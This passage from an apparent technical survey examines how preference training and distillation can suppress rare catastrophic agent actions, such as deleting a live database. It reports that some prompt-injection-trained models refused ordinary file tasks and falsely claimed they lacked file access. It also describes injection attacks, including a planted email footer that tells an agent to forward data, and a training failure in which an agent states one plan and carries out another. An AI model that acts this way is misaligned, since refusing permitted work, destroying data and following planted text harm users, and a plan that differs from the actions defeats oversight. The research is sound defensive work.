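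By then a DPO pair with β = 0.1 has almost no weight left, so further training changes little. A deletion written in the agent's own words has S = 0, and its log-probability falls by only 0.6, which leaves it with about 55 percent of its original probability. The expected number of deletions in ten million uses falls from 10 to about 5.5.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a similar process in models trained to refuse harmful prompts. The model first learns simple cues, such as the word "exploit". Once these cues have lowered the loss, little gradient remains for learning what the prompt asks for.

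The source of a text is an easy cue to learn. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right for 97.1 percent of new answers, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A classifier trained on answers with their words shuffled still reached 88.9 percent, and one given only the formatting reached 73.1 percent. Even the base and chat versions of one Qwen model could be told apart 96.8 percent of the time, so text from a model closely related to the agent can also be recognisably foreign. But answers generated by a single model with different sampling settings were almost indistinguishable.

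### When another source writes one side

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how the source of preference pairs affects safety training. They used six open Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, varying only the source of the responses. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5, the most harmful rating, counted as a successful attack.

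| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| SafeRLHF response that people preferred | The other SafeRLHF response | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from a pool of six similar models | Worst from the same pool | 28% | 3–45% |
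| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF response that people preferred | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the safest result for all six models. The three methods that paired another source's response with the model's own always ranked last, even when the other source was a stronger model. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the source of the responses barely affected scores on five general benchmarks.

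The DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but it fell slowly when the model wrote both the chosen and the rejected ones. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap. Across all the datasets, the pairs that were easiest to classify tended to produce the least safe models. Attack rates were lowest at moderate difficulty, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the hardest pairs contain too weak a safety signal.

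Removing likely cues from one of the worst datasets did not substantially lower its attack rate of 51 percent. The rate was 49 percent after matching the average lengths of the two sides, 60 percent after stripping out stray formatting, and 53 percent after keeping only pairs of equal relevance. None of these differences explains the failure by itself.

Bad labels may explain part of why the three worst methods did so poorly. These methods automatically labelled the model's own response as rejected, even if it was a good refusal. The models had already had some safety training, so they probably gave good refusals fairly often. In the other methods, a reward model or a person compared the two responses. The gap between 14 percent and the mixed pools' 22 to 28 percent is therefore a fairer estimate of how much foreign text worsens the results.

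The foreign text in the worst methods was also on the chosen side, so training pushed each model towards another source's wording and away from its own, including its refusals. A developer who collects catastrophes from elsewhere puts the foreign text on the rejected side instead, so training lowers the probability of text the agent would never write. This is less likely to damage the agent's existing caution, but the loss could fall just as quickly without teaching the agent anything about deletion. Wang and colleagues did not test foreign text on the rejected side.

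### Agents that refuse ordinary work

Shortcuts can also make an agent less useful. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested models trained to resist these attacks. It used 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking, travel and messaging.

Llama 3 8B began with a valid tool call in 96.9 percent of the tasks. After training with a method called SecAlign, it did so in 52.6 percent and refused in the rest. When asked to find a quarterly report, it replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed tools for this. It refused before reading any tool output, so planted text could not have caused the refusals. A model trained with a later version, Meta-SecAlign, made a valid first call in 94.8 percent of tasks.

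Li and Zhao also report that the three models completed 86.6, 63.9 and 85.6 percent of the tasks. These figures are less reliable because the completion and timeout rates add up to 100 percent for every model tested, which would mean no agent ever finished with a wrong answer. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), which used a different interface to AgentDojo, the undefended Llama 3.1 8B completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks, and Meta-SecAlign did not improve on that.

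A further test suggested that the model relies on surface cues. The SecAlign version of Llama 3 refused 14 of 31 harmless technical texts that combined security vocabulary with words such as "bypass", but only 1 of 30 that used such words in other contexts. Its detection of real attacks fell from 82.7 to 26.7 percent, but that drop is exaggerated because Li and Zhao selected more than half of the attacks from those that undefended models refused and defended models carried out.

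Meta-SecAlign differs from SecAlign in more than its use of the model's own text, so its better result may have other causes. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) built its pairs from a public dataset of tasks and answers. It took one task, such as writing a function that checks for prime numbers, and added an unrelated instruction to the end of its data, such as "Do dinosaurs exist?" The chosen response was the dataset's answer to the first task, and the rejected response was its answer to the second. An older OpenAI model had written both answers, so the two responses could not be told apart by their source.

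*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned a shortcut from the position of the planted instructions. They always came at the end in training, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input. In AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents, the last instruction can be the user's request, and the model then returned an empty answer. The researchers therefore moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data. They also replaced the dataset's preferred and rejected answers with the model's own. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately. InjecAgent is another test of attacks on agents.

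| Who wrote the answers | Position of the planted instruction | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | InjecAgent attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
| Older OpenAI model | End | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Older OpenAI model | Start or end | 15.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| The model itself | End | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Start or end | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% |
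| The model itself | Start or end | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Neither change was enough without the other. Training on GPT-5's answers kept the agent nearly as useful as before but left it much easier to attack. This is good evidence that high-quality text from another model cannot replace the model's own. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the final model completed far more tasks than the untrained one. Chen and colleagues could not fully explain that gain, and three other models lost one or two points with the same method.

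Self-generated answers therefore probably contributed to the difference between 52.6 and 94.8 percent, but they can't explain all of it. Li and Zhao's comparison also changed the position of the planted instruction and the starting model, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Their SecAlign pairs apparently also differed from the original ones. In their example, the chosen response refuses to follow the planted instruction and doesn't complete the user's task, whereas the original method's chosen response always completes it. Training on refusals could itself have taught the agent to say that it can't work with files.

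### Tests that separate the two explanations

The training loss on the disk-space pairs depends on only two kinds of trajectory. The table shows how, depending on what the agent has learned, log-probability changes for these two kinds and for two others that the pairs leave out.

| Trajectory | In the pairs? | Change if the agent learned the danger | Change if it learned the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
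| Agent's wording, cleans a cache | Chosen | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign wording, deletes the database | Rejected | −60 | −60 |
| Agent's wording, deletes the database | No | −60 | 0 |
| Foreign wording, cleans a cache | No | 0 | −60 |

The first two rows are the same under both explanations, so a low training loss can't show which is correct. The developer has to write examples of the other two kinds and compare the probabilities the model assigns them before and after training. The third row matters most for safety, because an agent that deletes a database in real use will do so in its own words. The fourth shows whether training suppressed the wording. Scoring the tool call separately from the reasoning before it helps, because small changes across hundreds of ordinary tokens could otherwise hide the change in the action's probability.

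In another test, the developer trains on deletions from three models and checks whether a fourth model's deletions also become less likely. If they don't, the agent has probably learned the style of the first three. A drop in likelihood is weaker evidence that the agent has learned to avoid deleting, because the fourth model's wording may simply resemble that of the other three. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training, the classifier attributed 82.8 percent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

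A developer can also run a classifier on the pairs before training the agent. Wang and colleagues' classifier read whole responses, but that would make even ideal pairs easy to separate here if every rejected trajectory contains a deletion and no chosen one does. The developer should first replace every tool call and its output with the same placeholder, then train the classifier on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. Accuracy near 50 percent means that the remaining text does little to distinguish chosen from rejected trajectories. If accuracy is 95 percent, the developer should check which words the classifier relies on. Words such as "Certainly" point to a difference in style, while "wipe the volume" describes the danger itself. The check takes little compute, since a simple classifier based on word counts correctly classified 85.5 percent of Sun and colleagues' chat answers.

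*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewords responses without changing their meaning and measures how much a reward model's preference shifts. Giving less weight to the pairs whose preference shifted most made the reward models more robust. The same measurement would work on the DPO margin during training. If rewording the reasoning while leaving the tool call unchanged cuts the margin from 6 to 1, most of the original margin came from the wording.

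### Removing the difference in style

One remedy is to use foreign text for both the chosen and the rejected responses. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, pairs drawn from a common pool led to about half the attack rate of pairs with foreign text on only one side, although better labels may account for some of the difference. Each side also has to contain a mix of sources. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs in which one model wrote the chosen responses and another wrote the rejected ones. A simple classifier could tell the two sides apart by style, and the paper links this to unstable training and worse performance.

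*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses ToolEmu pairs drawn from 27 models. An evaluator scored the trajectories, and the two in each pair had to differ by at least 2 points, so the same model could appear on either side. But if some models are consistently safer, the source model still partly predicts the label, so the developer should also balance how often each model appears on each side.

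Balancing the sources removes the shortcut, but it doesn't make the text resemble the agent's own. Both responses in each SecAlign pair came from the same source, yet an agent trained on the older model's answers completed only 15.5 percent of AgentDojo tasks, even after the researchers had varied the position of the planted instruction.

The developer could instead have one model, ideally the agent itself, paraphrase both sides. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing by a language model moves a text's style towards that model's own, so that classifiers often mistake the paraphraser for the author. However, a classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of all the answers still identified the original source 91.4 percent of the time. Preference training resembles that classifier because it also learns from the paraphrased text. Summarising each answer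 in one paragraph lowered the accuracy to 58.1 percent, so cutting the reasoning on both sides to a sentence or two may work better than paraphrasing it in full.

The agent can also write the examples from the start. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with refusals that the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse, and adopted the model's own. A developer could produce the rejected examples the same way, by telling the agent to act recklessly on a disposable server and then removing that instruction from the training example. The instruction might change the agent's tone as well as its actions, so these pairs would still need the classifier test.

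The last remedy is to edit one response as little as possible to make the other. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this for general ability rather than safety. Llama 3 8B answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo either made small improvements to each answer or wrote its own from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo's version was always the chosen response. After DPO on the edited answers, the best checkpoint scored about half a point above the original model on a difficult benchmark, while the best checkpoint trained on the answers from scratch scored 5 points below it.

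Pairs of the model's own answers did even better under DPO, gaining 4 points. The edited answers beat them, at 7.65 points, only with a different loss that explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Small edits therefore avoided the damage caused by foreign chosen responses.

For a catastrophic action, the edit goes in the rejected response, as in the good pair about `db_old_copy`. The reasoning before the call is the same in both responses, so it cancels out of the DPO margin and its wording can't lower the loss. If the trajectory continued after the call, differences in the later text could become a new cue, so it is safest to end both responses at the call.

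The edited call can still stand out if every edit inserts a command the agent rarely uses. So, as with `delete_directory`, the developer needs matching pairs in which the rare command is harmless and the chosen response uses it.

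## Can the penalty be confined to the dangerous part of a tool call?

Sometimes a single argument separates a catastrophic tool call from a harmless one. Suppose the agent with the full disk can call `delete_directory(path="/srv/build_cache")`, which frees space safely, or `delete_directory(path="/srv/db_old_copy")`, which destroys the live database. A developer can apply the training loss mainly to the tokens in the directory's name. Targeted losses have reduced side effects in several experiments, but nearly all of those involved chat or data extraction. The agent also doesn't always go wrong at the directory's name.

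### Where an unaimed penalty lands

Suppose the bad trajectory has 200 tokens, one of which is the directory's name. If the developer minimises the log-probability of the whole trajectory, each token's logit gets a downward push of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Part of the bad trajectory | Tokens | Average probability | Total push | Share of push |
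|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 190 | 0.8 | 38 | 95.7% |
| `delete_directory(path="/srv/` | 7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| `db_old_copy` | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.5% |
| Closing quotation mark and bracket | 2 | 0.999 | 0.002 | less than 0.01% |

The directory's name gets a larger push than any other token, but only 2.5 percent of the total. Most of the rest falls on reasoning that the agent should keep, such as listing the largest directories. GRPO's shared advantage spreads its penalty similarly.

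A DPO pair avoids this when its two trajectories are identical up to the directory's name, because the shared text cancels out of the loss. If another model wrote the rejected trajectory, or the agent wrote the two separately, the loss lowers the probability of all 200 tokens.

### Putting weights in the DPO loss

A developer can give each token its own weight in the DPO margin:

m = β [Σ u(t) log(π(w_t)/π_ref(w_t)) − Σ v(t) log(π(l_t)/π_ref(l_t))].

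Here w_t and l_t are the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and each probability depends on the text before that token. The weights u(t) and v(t) are fixed numbers, and setting them all to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The loss is still −log σ(m), so a training step moves the model's weights in the direction

β σ(−m) [Σ u(t) ∇log π(w_t) − Σ v(t) ∇log π(l_t)].

The weighted loss does not directly lower the probability of a rejected token with v(t) = 0. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss no longer follows exactly from the reinforcement learning objective behind DPO.

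If β = 0.1 and the chosen response's log-probability stays the same, an ordinary DPO pair's margin reaches 6 when the log-probability of each of the 200 rejected tokens falls by 0.3. The pair then has almost no further effect on training. If the developer masks every rejected token except the name, setting the other 199 token weights to 0, the same changes give a margin of only 0.03. The pair keeps more than 98 percent of its starting weight, and all of the push on the rejected side falls on the name.

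Masking also means the loss keeps pushing down the name's probability for longer. When the name has become a thousand times less likely, the margin is still only 0.69 and the pair has two-thirds of its starting weight. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 would bring the margin to 6.9 at that point and nearly end the push, but the push would also start ten times stronger.

### Finding the tokens that matter

The simplest way to set the weights is to compare the two responses and find the tokens that differ. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) did this for a Chinese-language model that holds practice conversations with autistic children. The model tended to agree with a child's wrong answers, often in a few words of its reply. GPT-4.1 edited replies as little as possible to make 912 pairs. The method doubled the weight of the differing tokens in the rejected reply and halved the weight of the shared ones.

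With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the weighted version of DPO avoided the fault in 92.3 percent of replies, compared with 86.8 percent for ordinary DPO. The test had 182 items, so the difference was ten replies, and it shrank to three when a different model judged them. The effect on fluency was clearer. After ordinary DPO, 4.13 percent of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.33 percent after the weighted version. Reducing the weight of shared tokens almost to zero made the model worse at avoiding the fault, which Lai and colleagues attribute to losing the context that stabilises training. The replies were about 15 characters long, so a trajectory with hundreds of reasoning tokens may need different weights.

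When both trajectories start with the same text, weighting only the rejected response can reinforce that text. With a weight of 1 on the chosen side and 0.5 on the rejected side, the shared tokens' contributions no longer cancel, and half the upward push remains. This could make the agent more likely to call `delete_directory` in that situation. Using the same weights for the shared start of both responses restores the cancellation.

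When the responses differ too much to compare word for word, the developer has to estimate which tokens are responsible. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) does this using the model's own confidence. They found that a few tokens have much larger gradients than the rest, and that the model gives most of them a low probability. If p is a token's probability, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so it tends to be large when p is small. Their method trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their response. These made up 40 to 49 percent of tokens.

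On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, applying this rule to DPO raised a Mistral model's win rate from 18.1 to 23.3 percent. Applying it to SimPO, a stronger variant of DPO, raised the rate from 27.1 to 28.9 percent. Selecting the same number of tokens at random instead lowered SimPO's rate to 23.3 percent. Confidence therefore helps choose which tokens to select, but it doesn't measure harm. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the low-confidence tokens and the harmful tokens overlapped by only about 60 percent, and ConfPO avoided the fault in 70.3 percent of replies.

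*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) learns the weights during training. Small networks take the reference model's internal state at each token and output a weight, which can be zero. When GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews, about 80 percent of tokens had zero weight at first, but as few as 20 percent did by the end of some runs. The method improved results on reasoning tasks by up to 2 percentage points. However, if most tokens end up with nonzero weights, the penalty is confined very little. The networks also learn from the same pairs as the model, so they could give high weights to wording foreign to the model if that separates the preferred response from the rejected one more easily than the deletion does.

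Other methods use different signals to identify the responsible tokens. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to judge which response is better and weights the tokens the model attends to while judging. *PORT* (2026) compares tokens' logits across a training batch to reduce the effect of wrong preference labels.

### Sparing the tokens the good response needs

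Dutulescu and colleagues instead estimate which penalties would hurt the chosen response. For each rejected token, they compute the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the chosen response. This is the same kind of quantity that determines whether pushing down a rejected response also pushes down the chosen one. They repeat the calculation with the average gradient of all the chosen responses in the dataset and keep the larger result, s(t). The token's weight is

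v(t) = σ(−s(t)/max|s|),

where the maximum is over the tokens of that response. A token whose gradient points the same way as the chosen response's gets a low weight. No weight exceeds 1, so the method can only reduce penalties.

In their examples, copied names and correct JSON structure got low weights, while invented content got higher ones. The markers around a block of code got a high weight if the user had forbidden them and a low weight otherwise. For the two deletion calls, the method should favour the right token, because raising the probability of `build_cache` lowers the probability of `db_old_copy` at the same position.

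The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on about 209,000 preference pairs. With the weighted version of DPO, it averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 for ordinary DPO, but the weighted version used a learning rate five times higher. A more informative test used equal learning rates and lowered β to 0.002, which lets the model move much further from the reference. The model trained with ordinary DPO lost nearly all its ability, while the weighted version's average rose to 47.82.

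Much of this stability came from a weaker penalty. The model scored 45.73 when every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, and 44.46 when the weights were random. Computing a weight for each token helped most on HumanEval+, a programming test, where the model scored 75.4, compared with 62.4 with equal weights. This is encouraging for coding agents, whose good and bad outputs share a lot of correct syntax. The weights took about 63 GPU-hours to compute, compared with 40 for a training run.

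The table shows these rules applied to the rejected trajectory above. The ConfPO result assumes that 40 percent of the reasoning tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the rest have a probability close to 1. The GAW-PO result uses the most favourable weights the formula allows.

| Rule | Weight on other tokens | Weight on `db_old_copy` | Name's share of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
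| ConfPO | 1 if uncertain, otherwise 0 | 1 | 2.6% |
| GAW-PO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 6.6% |
| TD-DPO | 0.5 | 2 | 9.4% |
| Full mask | 0 | 1 | 100% |

ConfPO hardly changes the share of the penalty that falls on the dangerous name, because the tokens it drops contributed almost no gradient. In a long trajectory, even the more selective token weights leave most of the penalty on harmless text. Only masking the other tokens, or training on a pair of responses that are identical up to the name, confines the penalty to that name.

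### Structured output and tool calls

Like JSON, a text format programs use to exchange records, a tool call surrounds a few important values with fixed names and punctuation. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied models that extract such records from scientific papers and medical messages, where a correct record and a wrong one may differ in one label. It measured which tokens the gradients acted on and found that a visible part of the updates from DPO and several variants went to brackets, field names and other fixed text. The correct label could also become less likely while the margin between the correct and wrong records grew.

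Their method keeps the DPO term and adds a supervised loss only on chosen tokens with probability below 0.87. It doesn't reduce the penalty on harmless rejected tokens. For the two deletion calls, the added loss would raise the probability of `build_cache` whenever the agent was unsure of it, but would not apply to the nearly certain brackets. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, which protected far fewer tokens, reduced scores on the medical messages by an average of 18.3 points.

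On the scientific papers, the method improved the extraction of relations between terms by an average of 7.9 points over supervised fine-tuning alone. It beat the best competing method in 39 of 42 comparisons across both datasets. Fodeh and colleagues built many of the rejected records from mistakes the model had made on held-out data. A developer could do the same by collecting the paths an agent confuses. Fodeh and colleagues mention tool arguments as future work.

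*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment with agents, scores arguments separately but does not confine the penalty to them. It trained agents with GRPO and scored their tool choice, arguments, final response and helpfulness. Programs check the arguments against rules, for example that a payment stays within set limits or that no argument contains a password. A similar rule could reject any path outside a permitted folder. The scores are combined into one reward for the whole trajectory, so a bad argument also lowers the probability of the reasoning before it. The rule has no effect until the agent produces a bad argument in training.

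With this reward, the average risk score of Qwen3-8B on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, while its score on ordinary tool calls fell from 83.7 to 79.5 percent. Removing the argument score lowered the risk score by another 6.2 points but also lowered the tool-call score by 3.8 points. The agent may have acted less, since 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmful ones in which it usually should not have called a tool. The argument score therefore seems to have helped the agent do its work correctly, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it helps an agent choose the right path in a permitted deletion.

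A developer can also attach the penalty to the step that causes the harm. RLVP did this by penalising only the tokens of a forbidden action, and datasets such as MobileGrail record which step was responsible. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checks for hazards after every step of a simulated computer task, because an agent might cause harm and then restore the visible state before the end. But it labels the whole trajectory unsafe after a single hazard. If the developer also records which step triggered the hazard, the steps before it can be left out of the penalty.

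### How an aimed penalty can miss

A penalty on one token may teach the agent to avoid a string rather than the harmful consequence. If every rejected call names `db_old_copy`, the agent may still delete a live database called `archive_2`. It may also stop writing `db_old_copy` in harmless calls, including the `list_open_files` call that would show the directory is in use. Training therefore needs many directory names, and some pairs in which a name rejected elsewhere is the correct argument. The developer can test the agent on names it did not see in training.

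The agent could also do the same damage with different text, such as by running `rm -rf` in a shell or deleting the parent directory. Suppose the agent has already written `delete_directory(path="/srv/` and the next token can be one of three. If it is a closing quotation mark, the call would delete everything in `/srv`, including the database. The table shows one gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone, and one on a pair that prefers `build_cache` to `db_old_copy`. Both steps omit the factors that DPO multiplies the gradient by.

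| Next token | Before | After the penalty alone | After the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation mark | 60% | 80.8% | 61.1% |
| `db_old_copy` | 30% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| `build_cache` | 10% | 8.2% | 27.7% |
| Total chance of destroying the database | 90% | 91.8% | 72.3% |

The penalty alone cuts the bad name's probability by almost two-thirds, but the risk to the database rises slightly. The pair helps because it shifts the lost probability to a safe alternative. The developer still has to check every known way of causing the harm and add a rejected example for each one that remains likely.

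Sometimes the agent makes the decision before it writes the call. If its reasoning says "`db_old_copy` is unused, so I'll delete it", the database name may have a probability of 0.99 when the agent writes the argument. Minimising log p then pushes on that token with a strength of only 0.01, and ConfPO would leave the token out. If the penalty did work, it would train the agent to write one plan and carry out another, which would make its reasoning less useful for monitoring.

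### Argument, call or plan

The developer should apply the penalty to the argument when the reasoning and the tool are right but the target is wrong. This is the case when an agent has permission to delete one directory but names a neighbouring one instead. It is also the case for GPT-5.6 Sol's substitution of three other virtual machines, provided that the model had not already decided on them in its earlier reasoning. The chosen response should differ from the rejected one only in naming the permitted target.

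The penalty should cover the whole call, including the tool's name, when no argument would make the call acceptable at that point. For example, if the agent has not checked whether any directory is in use, replacing `db_old_copy` with another unchecked name does not fix the mistake. The chosen response should inspect the directories first.

When the reasoning already contains the mistake, the developer has to change the agent's plan. To find where the mistake enters, the developer can cut the reasoning off after each sentence, append `delete_directory(path="/srv/` and compute the probability that the agent writes `db_old_copy` next. If that probability jumps from 0.001 to 0.9 after the agent writes that the copy is unused, the rejected part should begin with that sentence. In the chosen response, the agent can instead write at that point that the name does not prove the directory is unused,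 and then check for open files.

A plan can also be dangerous even when each call looks reasonable by itself. An agent might switch off backups to save space and later delete a volume it believes is backed up. The pair needs to include both steps, because penalising the volume's name would not address the missing backup. In the chosen trajectory, the agent should either keep the backups on or confirm that a usable one exists before deleting anything.

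## Can corrections be made on the agent's own trajectories instead?

Even a minimally edited deletion contains something the agent would almost never produce. Developers can instead keep the agent's own trajectories and take only the judgement of them from another source. One method is to let the agent fail, then train it on a corrected version of the attempt. Another is to have a safer "teacher" model give its own probability for every token the agent might write next. The first method works only on failures that occur. The second also covers actions the agent didn't sample, but the training signal for a rare action is roughly as small as the agent's probability of taking it.

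### Repairing failures the agent commits

Yin, Li and Wang (2026) describe a repair method called FATE in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*. It works in rounds of four steps:

1. The current agent attempts a set of training tasks. A checker scores each attempt on safety, completion of the task, avoidance of needless refusal and valid tool use, and keeps those that fall short on any of the four.
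2. The same agent reads the task, its failed attempt and the checker's feedback, and writes eight corrected attempts.
3. The software resets the environment, runs each correction and scores it again. It discards corrections that fall below set minimums on the last three scores, and any that another correction equals or beats on all four.
4. The agent trains on the best remaining corrections with supervised fine-tuning. A variant of GRPO then has it write new corrections and rewards them for their combined score.

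In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note. A planted footer contains an instruction to forward the note to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. In the selected repair, the agent copies the arrival time and sends nothing. Refusing the whole task would also have been safe, but the filter would discard a refusal because the user's request was legitimate.

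The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on new tasks from AgentDojo and AgentHarm.

| Training | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed under attack | AgentHarm requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| Imitating the failures | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Agent's own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| A stronger model's repairs | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
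| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

Attack success fell by 24 to 27 points in all five model families tested. Filtering the repairs seems to matter more than which model writes them, since a stronger model's repairs did nearly as well as the agent's own. But more than half of the attacks still succeeded. The paper's headline reduction of 33.5 percent is relative to the untrained model. Filtering the available tools, without any training, lowered attack success to 55.2 percent, but the agent then completed only 31.2 percent of tasks.

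Both training stages also show the agent its failed attempt and the feedback, which it won't have in normal use. The gains on ordinary tasks therefore depend on the agent generalising from correcting a mistake to not making it.

FATE can't start from a failure that never occurs. If the agent deletes the production database once in a million attempts, there is almost never a deletion to repair, and writing more repairs per failure doesn't change this. The developer could insert a written deletion at the second step, but the supervised stage would only make the repair of that deletion more likely, which would hardly change the already tiny chance that the agent deletes the database.

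Running FATE on a copy of the customer's server is more promising. A hundred attempts there would give about 20 deletions of `db_old_copy` to repair.

### Scoring every possible next token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match a teacher's probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollout, and the teacher reads the same text and gives its own probability for every possible next token. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the loss in Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, is

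L = E[Σ D(p_t, q_t)].

Here p_t and q_t are the student's and teacher's distributions over the next token at position t, the sum runs over the positions in a rollout, and the average E is over rollouts the student samples. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text instead. D is usually one of two versions of the KL divergence:

- Forward KL: Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))
- Reverse KL: Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

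Both sums run over the whole vocabulary, so the loss includes tokens that no rollout contains. If the agent cleans a cache, the loss at that position still has a term for starting a deletion, which GRPO's loss lacks.

The loss also stops pushing once the student matches the teacher. If the teacher assigns the same probabilities to cleaning and asking as the agent does, those probabilities stay in place, which limits the squeezing that minimising log p causes.

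Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, measured this kind of side effect after training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to resist planted instructions. On 500 harmless questions, distillation from a copy of the model changed its next-token probabilities, measured by forward KL, 29 times less than DPO did and 44 times less than supervised fine-tuning did.

### How hard the loss pushes on a rare deletion

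Piskorz and colleagues also give the gradients. For the logit of action a, they are

- Forward KL: p(a) − q(a)
- Reverse KL: p(a) [log(p(a)/q(a)) − KL(p ‖ q)]

If the teacher assigns the deletion a lower probability than the agent does, the forward push can't exceed p(a). The reverse push is p(a) times a logarithm, which grows slowly. The table applies both formulas to three situations with invented probabilities. In each, the teacher and the agent assign the same relative probabilities to all actions other than the deletion.

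| Situation | Agent's probability | Teacher's probability | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disk-space task, whole deletion as one action | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000007 |
| Choosing `prod-db` after `delete_volume(id="` | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Deleting `db_old_copy` on the customer's server | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.88 |

With a step size of 1 and the other logits held fixed, halving the deletion's probability in the first row would take about a million updates with forward KL and about 150,000 with reverse KL. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the reverse-KL gradient vanishes as the student's probability approaches zero. It describes this as a limit on training speed, since the best solution is still to match the teacher.

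The expected push from reinforcement learning with a penalty of −100 is about 0.0001, much larger than the push from distillation. But almost no batch produces it, while distillation applies its push whenever the agent reaches the situation.

Even this small push can be outweighed if the teacher disagrees with the agent about common actions. Suppose the teacher is more cautious, asking the user 90 percent of the time and cleaning a cache only 9 percent of the time. One forward-KL step of size 1 would make the deletion about 63 percent more likely, because lowering the logit for cleaning frees probability for every other action. Later steps could reverse this increase.

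With reverse KL, training might even raise the deletion's logit. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) shows that training lowers a token's logit only if log(p/q) exceeds the KL divergence, where p is the agent's probability for the token and q is the teacher's. The divergence here is about 1.87, so for the deletion's logit to fall, the teacher would have to assign the deletion less than about a sixth of the agent's probability.

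The first row also treats the deletion as one action, but real distillation scores one token at a time. The agent writes `delete_volume` in only one of 10,000 rollouts, so the teacher rarely scores the choice of `prod-db`. If the teacher doesn't penalize deleting volumes in general, the other 9,999 rollouts contain no correction for the agent to learn from.

### Shortcuts that lose the rare token

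Comparing whole distributions takes a lot of memory, so developers often compute only part of the loss. The simplest shortcut scores only the token the student sampled. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a common version of this shortcut gives the right gradient only on average. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, a rare action would almost never be sampled, so the loss would almost never include a direct term for it.

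Another shortcut keeps only the agent's most likely tokens. If it ignores the rest, a rare deletion gets no training signal. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the remaining tokens into one bucket and compares the bucket's total probability under the agent and the teacher. This lowers the deletion's probability only if the agent gives the whole bucket more probability than the teacher does. If the teacher gives the deletion less probability than the agent does, but gives the other rare tokens enough extra probability to offset the difference, the comparison would not discourage the deletion.

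A developer who wants to reach unsampled actions therefore needs to compute the full loss, or at least include the dangerous tokens among those compared.

### What the safety experiments found

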